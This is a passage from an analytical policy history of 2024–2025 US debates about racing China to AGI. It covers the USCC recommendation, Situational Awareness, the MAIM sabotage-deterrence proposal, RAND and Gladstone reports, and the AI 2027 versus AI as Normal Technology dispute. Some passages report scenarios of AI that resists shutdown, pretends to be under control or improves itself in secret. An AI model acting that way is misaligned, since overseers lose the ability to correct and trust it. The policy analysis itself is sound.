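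### The evidence behind it

The recommendation is part of USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of more than 60 pages that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The chapter contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. The Chinese government adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in May 2024 it announced a further $47.5 billion for its chip industry. Chinese military contracts for AI covered autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance and predicting when equipment would need repair.

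None of this is evidence of a race to AGI. The chapter's AI findings mostly concern factories, surveillance, weapons and the supply of chips. Neither its discussion of chips, computing power, models and data nor its closing pages on what the findings mean for the United States mention AGI.

Much of the evidence also suggests that the United States was ahead. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind their American peers. Industry insiders told the New York Times that the gap was at least a year, and the newspaper reported that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States. By some measures, two Chinese models had reached about the level of GPT-4 by June 2024, more than a year after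 its release.

A country that is ahead may still have good reason to speed up, and the commissioners could have learned more from their classified briefings than the public chapter includes. But they were asking Congress for a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, and the public case for it is thin. The staff's knowledge of AI was also uneven. The report refers to the product that surprised China in late 2022 as "ChatGPT-3", a name OpenAI never used.

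Commissioners went further in interviews. Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He also argued that countries that exploit a new technology first can shift the balance of power. That argument would apply even if China were not racing towards AGI and were only trying to put ordinary AI into its factories and armed forces.

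Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume it could discover at any moment that China was further ahead than anyone had thought, and shouldn't rely on its intelligence agencies for a warning. He was still making the same case in May 2025, saying, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Kuiken's assumption has some merit as a precaution, because a large programme takes years to set up and intelligence agencies do miss things. But it is nearly worthless as evidence about China, since finding no Chinese AGI project would not change it. He treated the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as the kind of surprise he had warned about. It did surprise many Americans, but DeepSeek released its model for anyone to download. Its success therefore shows that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders, and very little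 about a secret government programme.

Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken said there were risks to confront along the way, but that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His answer addressed who should own AGI, but if nobody can control it, the owner's form of government may not matter much. Aschenbrenner at least wanted to use part of an American lead to work on this problem, which the commission's recommendation doesn't mention.

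### Did Aschenbrenner inspire the recommendation?

*Situational Awareness* came out early enough to have influenced the commission's AGI recommendation. The commission's report was current to 11 October 2024, so its members had four months to read the essays, which had been circulating in Washington by then. The chapter draws partly on USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), a hearing held on 1 February, before the essays came out. The AGI recommendation has so little to do with the rest of the chapter that it looks like a late addition, and a commissioner who had read the essays that summer might well have added it.

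The commission's proposal also resembles *Situational Awareness*. Both called for the government to back a national effort, through private companies, to reach AGI before China. The commission may or may not have arrived at the idea independently. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one commenter was distraught at the news and thought the movement had contributed to it, because many important people had read "Leopold's report". Another suggested that Ivanka Trump's praise for the essays might turn out to matter more than the commission.

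Neither commenter offered evidence that any commissioner had read the essays. The most useful evidence comes from Kuiken, who told Axios that he "put this idea on the table". In the published interview, which Axios shortened, he explains why without mentioning Aschenbrenner. He could have left Aschenbrenner out for many reasons, but the reasons he gave for the proposal were Chinese secrecy and American complacency, which had worried the commission long before 2024.

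The chapter doesn't discuss Aschenbrenner in its account of the AI competition. The notes to its introduction to AI cite Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, IBM and several think tanks. The staff were also willing to cite informal online sources, since other parts of the chapter cite posts on Medium, Substack and X. If any of the chapter's more than 600 notes cites Aschenbrenner, that would show only that a staff member knew the essays, because the chapter makes no argument about AGI for them to support.

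The commission's omissions seem more telling. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was to stop China from stealing the labs' secrets, but the AGI recommendation contains nothing about guarding model weights or vetting researchers. It also gives no date for AGI and doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, which is his whole reason for expecting a short lead to be decisive. Someone who took the idea from him would have kept the conclusion and dropped most of the argument, as people often do with long essays.

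Another possible source is SCSP's blueprint, which combined AGI, China and the Manhattan Project before Aschenbrenner published. SCSP's very demanding definition of AGI is also closer to the commission's than his is, so the proposal could easily have come about without him.

At least one of the twelve commissioners had probably heard of the essays by October 2024, but no commissioner's statement, and nothing in the chapter's account of AI, links the recommendation to the essays. Unless a commissioner says otherwise, the recommendation is best treated as a parallel argument.

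The comparison with the Manhattan Project also had critics. In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the writer doubts that an effort to make a handful of bombs is a good model for building AGI, or that nuclear weapons are a good analogy for its purpose. The writer takes Aschenbrenner's version of the comparison more seriously because it is based on cost. If AGI needs data centres worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion, the government might have to be involved whether or not AGI resembles nuclear weapons.

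### A project that invites sabotage

The best-known alternative appeared in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. Nine months earlier, SCSP, which Schmidt chairs, had cited the original Manhattan Project as an example for the country to follow.

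Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object first that China would have a strong reason to stop such a project before it succeeded. If the United States built superintelligence and kept control of it, China might be at America's mercy permanently; if it lost control, everyone might die. They think supporters of a crash programme assume that China would do nothing.

Stopping a national project might not be very hard. Its computers would fill enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. Spies could corrupt a training run from inside, hackers could attack the cooling or power supply, and missiles could hit the data centre as a last resort. A bigger, more visible project makes a better target. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, whose best guess for 2027 depends on a single training cluster costing $100 billion or more.

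"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a stand-off in which no government makes a bid for AI dominance, because each knows that its rivals would respond with sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the United States and China are already in this position. To keep the stand-off stable, it recommends that governments tell each other which projects would provoke a response and how that response would escalate from spying to open attack. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill few people.

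Ordinary AI development would continue under this scheme, and only an attempt to leap ahead to superintelligence would be unacceptable. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and they want the United States to make more of its own chips and use AI in its armed forces.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) aims to provide some of the benefits of an arms-control treaty, which Aschenbrenner had dismissed as fanciful, without relying on governments to keep their promises. Instead, it relies on the threat that rivals would disable the data centres of any government that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI.

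This depends on whether sabotage would reduce China's expected loss by more than the harm it would bring on China, as an invented example shows. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 20% chance of leaving it permanently subordinate, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 20. Sabotage that works half the time would reduce that loss by 10, so China will attack if it expects less than 10 in harm from retaliation and other effects. If it expects 5, it attacks, and an American government that understands this doesn't start the project.

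Suppose the Americans spread the work over many hidden and well-defended sites, so that sabotage works only one time in five. An attack would then reduce China's expected loss from subordination by 4 but still cause it a loss of 5, so China holds back and the project goes ahead. If Chinese analysts later raise the chance of subordination from 20% to 30%, an attack would reduce the expected loss by 6 and be worthwhile again, even though the project hasn't changed.

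### RAND's reply to the deterrence scheme

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied within days in a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They accepted that competition over AI could become dangerous but didn't think the comparison with nuclear deterrence was sound.

During the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, an event everyone could recognise, and had enough protected missiles to make the threat believable. MAIM requires a government to attack preventively. The government has to decide when a rival's research has become intolerable, although no agreed sign separates a bid for superintelligence from a large commercial training run. It also has to be fairly sure that sabotage will work, which becomes harder as developers spread their computing over more places. Bombing a data centre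 on another nuclear power's territory may also start the war that the scheme was supposed to prevent.

RAND seems right that the analogy is weak, but this doesn't answer the objection to a crash programme. The incentive to attack, which Deogin had already raised in July 2024, exists whether or not an attack would be wise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more convincing about the danger of a national project than about their method of keeping the peace. A government could accept their warning and decide against a rush to AGI without adopting a policy of threatening other countries' data centres.

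Kuiken's assumption is a further problem for MAIM, because deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can see what the other is building. If China's best work is "behind the curtain", the United States can't threaten it, and only China can use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

Both the March paper and the reply bear directly on Aschenbrenner's argument about The Project, since any government-led race to superintelligence would face the same threat. But that isn't evidence that he prompted either of them. By then the commission had put the same idea into an official report, so an author could have objected to it without reading the essays.

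### Five problems for the Senate

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, from another group at RAND, published a paper in February 2025 on what AGI would mean for national security if it came soon. Mitre presented its argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, a lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

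The question somewhat resembles Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers, but Mitre gave no forecast and called the pace of progress towards AGI "uncertain and hotly debated". He argued that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be serious enough to plan for. He also defined AGI more loosely than the commission did, as human-level or superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks.

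| Problem | What Mitre describes | Nearest idea in *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyber strike so complete that the victim can't strike back | A short lead in superintelligence that decides a war |
| Systemic shifts | A change in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI | An upheaval in military power, led by whoever gets there first |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" that talks amateurs through making dangerous weapons | Superintelligence that makes new weapons of mass destruction possible |
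| Artificial entities | A system that acts on its own and resists shutdown | Loss of control during an intelligence explosion |
| Instability | Rivals who misjudge each other's progress and act too early | A neck-and-neck race with no time for safety |

The overlap is broad, but anyone who thought seriously about AGI and war would probably arrive at much of this list, so the differences are better evidence of what Mitre thought. On systemic shifts, he cited Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* and told senators that those who adopted a military technology well have tended to do better than those who invented it. If Horowitz's pattern holds for AGI, a lead of a year or two is worth much less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and the United States should worry about both whether its labs are ahead and whether its armed forces can use AI.

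Aschenbrenner would answer that AGI breaks the pattern, because a country that automates AI research could pull far ahead before its rivals have finished adopting the previous system. The disagreement is then about his claim of a tenfold speed-up, which has not been measured.

They also disagree about instability. Aschenbrenner hoped that a long American lead would make the race safer. Mitre warned that pursuing superiority could cause a conflict instead of deterring one, and that governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology. In the example above, China's decision to attack changed when its estimate did. A confident announcement that AGI is two years away, even a wrong one, could have that effect on a nervous government, and so could an official American programme for "racing to" AGI.

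Mitre didn't ask the senators for such a programme. He suggested that the Department of Defense use the five problems to judge its next National Defense Strategy. RAND later also began planning for AGI through exercises.

The testimony makes a parallel argument and doesn't cite Aschenbrenner. Apart from RAND's own paper, its notes cite an Atlantic article on the debate over AI's pace, Horowitz's book and 2023 Senate testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Mitre cites Bengio's testimony, which is almost a year older than Aschenbrenner's essays, on the danger that a system might resist being turned off. The notes don't show whether Mitre and Predd drew on Aschenbrenner for the longer February paper, but they could have identified the five problems without him.

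### Gladstone AI plans for a project

The clearest link to Aschenbrenner in these months comes from Gladstone AI, a small company that studies AI and national security. In April 2025 it published *America's Superintelligence Project* by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wanted to know how the government could run a superintelligence project if it decided to have one. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special-forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers.

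The Harrises credit Aschenbrenner in their summary with popularising the idea of a national project. In their introduction, they retell his argument about effective compute, his expectation that a shock will wake up the security agencies, and his prediction that proposals which seem outrageous now will then reach the president's desk. They broadly agree with him and expect the need for such a project to become obvious very suddenly. They wrote the report so that somebody would have thought about the details beforehand.

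The report builds on The Project, but much of its evidence has a separate origin. The Harrises' earlier investigation into the national-security side of advanced AI ran from 2022 to early 2024, before the essays appeared. People inside the labs told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. The Harrises also say that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. As evidence that the idea had reached the mainstream, they link to the essays and to a social-media post by Ivanka Trump.

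They also cite the commission's recommendation as one of several growing calls for government involvement. They don't suggest that Aschenbrenner was behind it. They had good reason to mention any such connection, and they were well placed to hear of one because they had visited dozens of congressional offices to find out what legislators would accept.

The commission wanted the United States to race China to AGI, but the Harrises think the country isn't ready. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that until this changes "there is no lead for us to lose". Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies don't, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. Money and contracts that only helped the labs move faster would make this worse.

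The Harrises also argue that security work should start before anyone is certain about AGI. Data centres rely on Chinese components, replacing the suppliers would take years, and the construction of secure sites can't be hurried later. Some lab employees told them that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. The Harrises admit, though, that superintelligence may not arrive soon and that it may be impossible to control.

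Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and the report has long redactions, so outsiders can't check its most alarming claims. Lab employees who agree to discuss bad security with investigators are also likely to be the most worried about it. The general finding is still plausible, given Google DeepMind's low rating of its own security. The report also lists several public cases of Chinese spying on American technology companies, including that of a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets.

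Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the Harrises expect sabotage. National-security professionals described to them a scenario in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's remaining work, and gives the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see such a threat as a reason not to start a crash programme, but the Harrises would build the project to withstand it, with security designed in from the beginning and intelligence operations to disrupt rival projects abroad. If the Harrises are right about how deeply China has penetrated the labs, sabotage would at first be much easier for China than for the United States, so deterrence would hardly be mutual.

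## April to June 2025: policy organisations adopt and rebut AI 2027

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, endorsed AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, the day it came out. Later that month, a writer in a free-market think tank's magazine dismissed the scenario as closer to mental illness than to forecasting, and two Princeton computer scientists published an essay that many readers came to treat as the opposite of AI 2027.

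### An endorsement from a co-author's old group

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027: A Logical Progression to Crisis* (2025) retold the main steps of the forecast, up to the decision whether to pause, push ahead or even attack rivals, and disputed none of them. The group found the speed most compelling, writing that if AI can do years of research in weeks, a small lead becomes insurmountable within a few months.

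Its evidence that this could happen by 2027 was thin. It mentioned the recent improvement in AI agents and a message urging Google's employees to work harder because "the final race to AGI is afoot". The improvement is relevant, but the message only shows what Google wanted its staff to believe.

The group then used the scenario to argue for measures it had already suggested to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan. Above all, it wanted the government to carry out national-security audits of the most advanced AI systems. It also wanted officials to collect data on cyber incidents from AI companies, and faster research into how AI systems reach their answers. It wrote that the United States had to act whether superintelligence arrived in one year or ten. The group's summary of the scenario left out China, including the theft of Agent-2's weights, which would have supported the case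 for auditing the labs.

The endorsement is also not very independent. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's co-authors, founded the Center for AI Policy, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, a biography from an AI safety training programme. Larsen (2023) signed a letter to the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee as the group's executive director, but he had left that job by the time AI 2027 came out. Scene Wiki's *Thomas Larsen*, an index to Scott Alexander's blog, quotes Alexander calling him the former executive director, and the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* lists Green-Lowe in the post. The group's website also has a short biography of Larsen that gives no role or dates, so it is unclear whether he still had a formal tie to it.

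The Center for AI Policy's article endorsing AI 2027 describes the scenario's authors as a team of experts that includes a former OpenAI researcher. It doesn't mention Larsen, so a congressional aide who read it wouldn't have learned that the group's founder helped write the scenario. Nothing suggests that he arranged the endorsement. He had set the group up to work on the danger that the scenario describes, and its staff would probably have liked AI 2027 whoever wrote it. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that the scenario had won over anyone new. The group's model law, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, published on 29 April, is poor evidence too. It would have required testing of advanced AI systems, and the group had already supported AI testing in a letter to the White House budget office on 18 March.

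Larsen had also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations to warn about superintelligence. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), posted on 9 April, praises the scenario highly, but its writer expected a backlash if 2027 passed without a catastrophe, and wished the authors had warned of this more prominently than in a footnote. According to MIRI, nobody connected with the scenario put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95%, and most probably put the chance of superintelligence by 2045 well below 90%.

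MIRI therefore wanted some effort to go into futures in which AI develops slowly, including work on geopolitical stability, climate change and general prosperity. It also gave this advice because it thinks every current route through superintelligence ends in disaster, and if governments paused AI, people would have to solve those problems themselves. AI 2027 acknowledged the point about the backlash only in November, in a note added to its front page.

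### The case that progress was slowing

The harshest rebuttal of the scenario came from Brian Chau in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Chau told his newsletter readers that he had thought AI 2027 "more deserving of derisive tweets than formal rebuttals", but welcomed the chance to teach more people about diffusion curves. Reason, a libertarian magazine, identifies him as executive director of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". The Alliance now lists him as a former director, and it is unclear whether he still ran it when he wrote the article. Either way, he had taken a side before the scenario appeared, as the Center for AI Policy had.

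Chau mainly disputes the speed of AI research. He argues that AI 2027 assumes progress will compound at a fixed or rising rate without interruption, whereas every major field of research eventually reaches diminishing returns. Physics, chemistry, antibiotics, railways and computer processors all followed an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He thinks AI is already starting to level off.

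In support, he quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests that the computing power different tasks need follows a bell curve when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Suppose the middle task needs six OOMs more computing power than we have today, about two-thirds of tasks lie within three OOMs of that middle, and computing power grows by one OOM a year. Under these assumptions, AI could do about 2% of tasks now, 16% in three years, 50% in six, 84% in nine and 98% in twelve.

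In this invented example, progress speeds up until AI can do half of all tasks, then slows down. So an S-curve alone can't show that AI was slowing in 2025. Chau also needed to show that AI had passed the middle of the curve, but he mentions only "preliminary evidence", which he doesn't describe. There was also evidence that it hadn't. METR had just found that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was improving at an accelerating rate, as the Center for AI Policy told its readers. Scores on the ARC puzzles that Kannegieter had relied on also kept rising for more than a year after Chau wrote.

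AI 2027 is compatible with AI research levelling off one day, because its scenario needs only a few more years of rapid progress and the levelling off could come after superintelligence. Chau's better point is that the remaining problems may be getting harder faster than researchers' tools improve. If so, automated researchers might do a great deal of work for small gains. Aschenbrenner had estimated the opposite from a few years of data, and Chau offers no figures to counter his estimate.

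Chau also accuses Kokotajlo and colleagues of selling an inevitable catastrophe to justify heavy regulation, and compares their story to "confessions from a psychiatric ward". AI 2027 had warned that dismissing it as hype would be "a grave mistake". Its writers said they had no wish to hype AI but found superintelligence by the end of the decade strikingly plausible. They didn't call catastrophe inevitable, and they proposed no regulation. Still, Chau had some reason to worry about how others would use the story. The Center for AI Policy had attached its own proposals to it on the first day and had a model law ready within the month.

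Chau's case against regulation rests mostly on cost. He cites Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, who estimated the cost of complying with existing AI rules at between $4 billion and $177 billion. Rinehart also found that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. Chau argues that start-ups can't absorb such costs as easily as large companies, so regulation protects the companies already in the lead. He welcomed the California governor's veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, as a sign that politicians were becoming more sceptical.

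The worry about start-ups is reasonable, but whether an audit is worthwhile also depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. Chau treats the harm as science fiction because he believes AI progress is slowing. If he is wrong about that, his cost figures aren't enough to support his conclusion. He is also mistaken in saying that European law at the time didn't govern AI specifically, since the European Union's AI Act was already in force.

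### Too many steps?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the scenario's form. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his original verdict that it was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He gave a very small probability that events would go exactly as described.

That is true of any detailed story about the future. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same dispute. Supporters of detailed scenarios think they force critics to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that a scenario can be implausible even if each of its steps is plausible.

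Both are right, and the arithmetic weakens AI 2027 less than it first appears to, because the main warning doesn't depend on every step. If China never steals Agent-2, OpenBrain can still automate its research, and if OpenBrain fails, another company may succeed. Kokotajlo and colleagues also admitted that they had set themselves "an impossible task", which they compared to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. To refute the warning as well as the story, a critic has to attack a claim that nearly every version of the story shares, most obviously the claim that AI which automates AI research will soon transform the world.

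### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, made that attack on 15 April in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

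In their introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "a separate species". They don't name AI 2027, which had come out only twelve days earlier, when their four-part essay was presumably well under way. The essay is best read as a rival account that happened to appear at the same time.

Readers soon treated the two works as opposites anyway. By 6 May the two sides were debating in public. In June, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) used Kokotajlo's scenario to introduce the essay, then argued that AI is far harder to understand than electricity. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, used the two works to represent "two different visions of how these next years will unfold", according to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario,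 accepted the role with some reluctance. "Circumstances seem to have cast us as foils", it wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its long reply to the essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that much has to happen between the laboratory and deployment. A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes four stages: developers improve a model, somebody turns it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

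Chau thinks that AI itself is slowing down, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think its effects will be slow even if models keep improving rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, the pair wrote that their new admirers had probably misunderstood it. They said that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. That is consistent, but it means that many headlines about AI can't count as evidence for or against them.

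### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectation of slow adoption partly on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting which criminals will reoffend. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They conclude that adoption stays slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm, and that regulators often keep it slow. The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy an AI tool, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used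 AI daily or several times a week.

The two sides partly measure different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, but the hospital may work much as it did before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but spent at most 3.5% of working hours using it. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

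AI 2027's better answer is that its scenario needs only three early adopters: the AI labs, the government and the armed forces. The labs already use their own models and face little regulation. Slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion inside OpenBrain. If this is right, most of the evidence on adoption concerns how soon ordinary people would notice the change, and has little bearing on whether it could happen.

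### What intelligence alone can't do

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments does apply inside the labs. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads and couldn't safely rush the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem with drugs, economic policy and anything else that requires experiments on people. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It infers that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns too little from each example, and it sees no reason why AI couldn't become at least as efficient as people.

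The comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. Better learning also can't shorten an experiment whose result takes years to appear. Even a highly intelligent system couldn't find out by next month whether a new drug causes cancer after ten years, although it might reduce the number of drugs that need such a trial. Software research has fewer delays of this kind, so the argument is weaker for the field on which AI 2027 depends most.

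Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically. The number of papers was doubling in under two years, but researchers in the field tend to crowd around popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, had dominated for most of a decade. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which AI starts improving itself. The AI Futures Project responds that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous too, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." It agrees that automation will increase gradually but denies that this makes much difference.

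The AI 2027 team called AI self-improvement their key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and were puzzled that the pair's essay gave it so little space. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their guide that even an AI that improved its own design couldn't remove outside obstacles, such as the need for real-world data and the slowness of institutions. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI did begin to improve itself, which gives officials something to watch for.

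Narayanan and Kapoor argue that minds can't all be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so they prefer to ask how much power a technology gives people to change their surroundings. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size also has several meanings, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. The joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent system would have much power, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

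Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They don't expect AI to be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the savannah, where accurate forecasting wasn't rewarded, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit. In their guide, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that he had missed the point. They think people's abilities come mostly from their tools, and that better AI will also improve the human forecasters who use it. That defence makes sense, but it brings the prediction close to saying that a person using a good AI will keep up with the AI alone, which may be true only because the AI does the work.

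### Policy for a slow future

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank on *AI as Normal Technology* summarise the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience means preparing to absorb and respond to harm that nobody can predict in detail, without trying to prevent all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

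A legal scholar in Jotwell, a journal of academic reviews, took Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature. Narayanan doesn't go that far. He rejects extraordinary steps such as a pause or a ban on open-source AI, but told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that "well-understood market and regulatory interventions" could make AI safe. He and Kapoor also think developers can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to share people's aims. AI 2027 strongly disagrees, since its race ending is about a system that pretends to be under control.

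Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, held the debate on 6 May, with Eli Lifland speaking for AI 2027 and Kapoor for the essay. The fullest account comes from a blogger, dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Kapoor expected many workers to move into checking and supervising AI. Lifland thought such jobs would last only until AI became better at checking too. He conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but considered rapid progress much more likely. Both agreed that governments should make AI companies' abilities more visible and prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses.

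dkalish thought many policymakers in Washington already held something like the normal-technology view, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had simply stated it better. Those policymakers also worried about China, though, and on that subject AI 2027 had much more to offer them. It describes spying on the labs and a race between governments, while Narayanan and Kapoor had little to say about either.

None of the critics in these months seriously examined how AI 2027 expects China to behave. Alexander himself took the question further in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines China three months behind in a race for a decisive weapon, having to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. He thinks that, at best, both governments would see this coming and make a deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had used nearly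 the same reasoning a month earlier to argue against a national project.

### What both groups could sign

A brief search found no direct reply to AI 2027 from RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies or Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in these months. It is unclear whether Brookings, Carnegie, the Council on Foreign Relations, Cato or other large think tanks published one. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed the scenario in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, an episode of a podcast that Lawfare publishes in cooperation with Brookings. The interview reached a policy audience, but it doesn't represent a Brookings position.

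In July 2025, CSET hosted a workshop where Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay and brought in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) came out in November and lists eleven points of agreement.

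Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which both groups define more strictly than most people define AGI. It means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. Both groups expect AI to behave more or less like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but they think the world would be far from normal if that happened within ten years.

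| Subject | What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Automating part of AI research | Progress speeds up, but not dramatically, because other parts hold it back | Whether full automation would remove the limits |
| Tests of AI | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score reveals about doing a real job |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
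| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and AI shouldn't control critical systems | Whether other controls would hold against superintelligence |
| Self-improvement in secret | It would be dangerous, and governments should look out for it | Whether it would cause an intelligence explosion |

The first row contains a larger concession than it seems to, because the AI 2027 team accepts that automating some of a researcher's work leaves the rest as a bottleneck, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. The team adds in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last few jobs take a long time to automate. The two groups still disagree greatly about what comes later, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

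Both groups want the law to require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to examine systems during and after training. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The joint essay doesn't call for a pause, a treaty or a national project, but its audits are close to what the Center for AI Policy had asked for in April. Chau had treated such rules as the product of an imaginary danger. Narayanan and Kapoor support the audits even though they don't expect superintelligence and think that danger is very unlikely.

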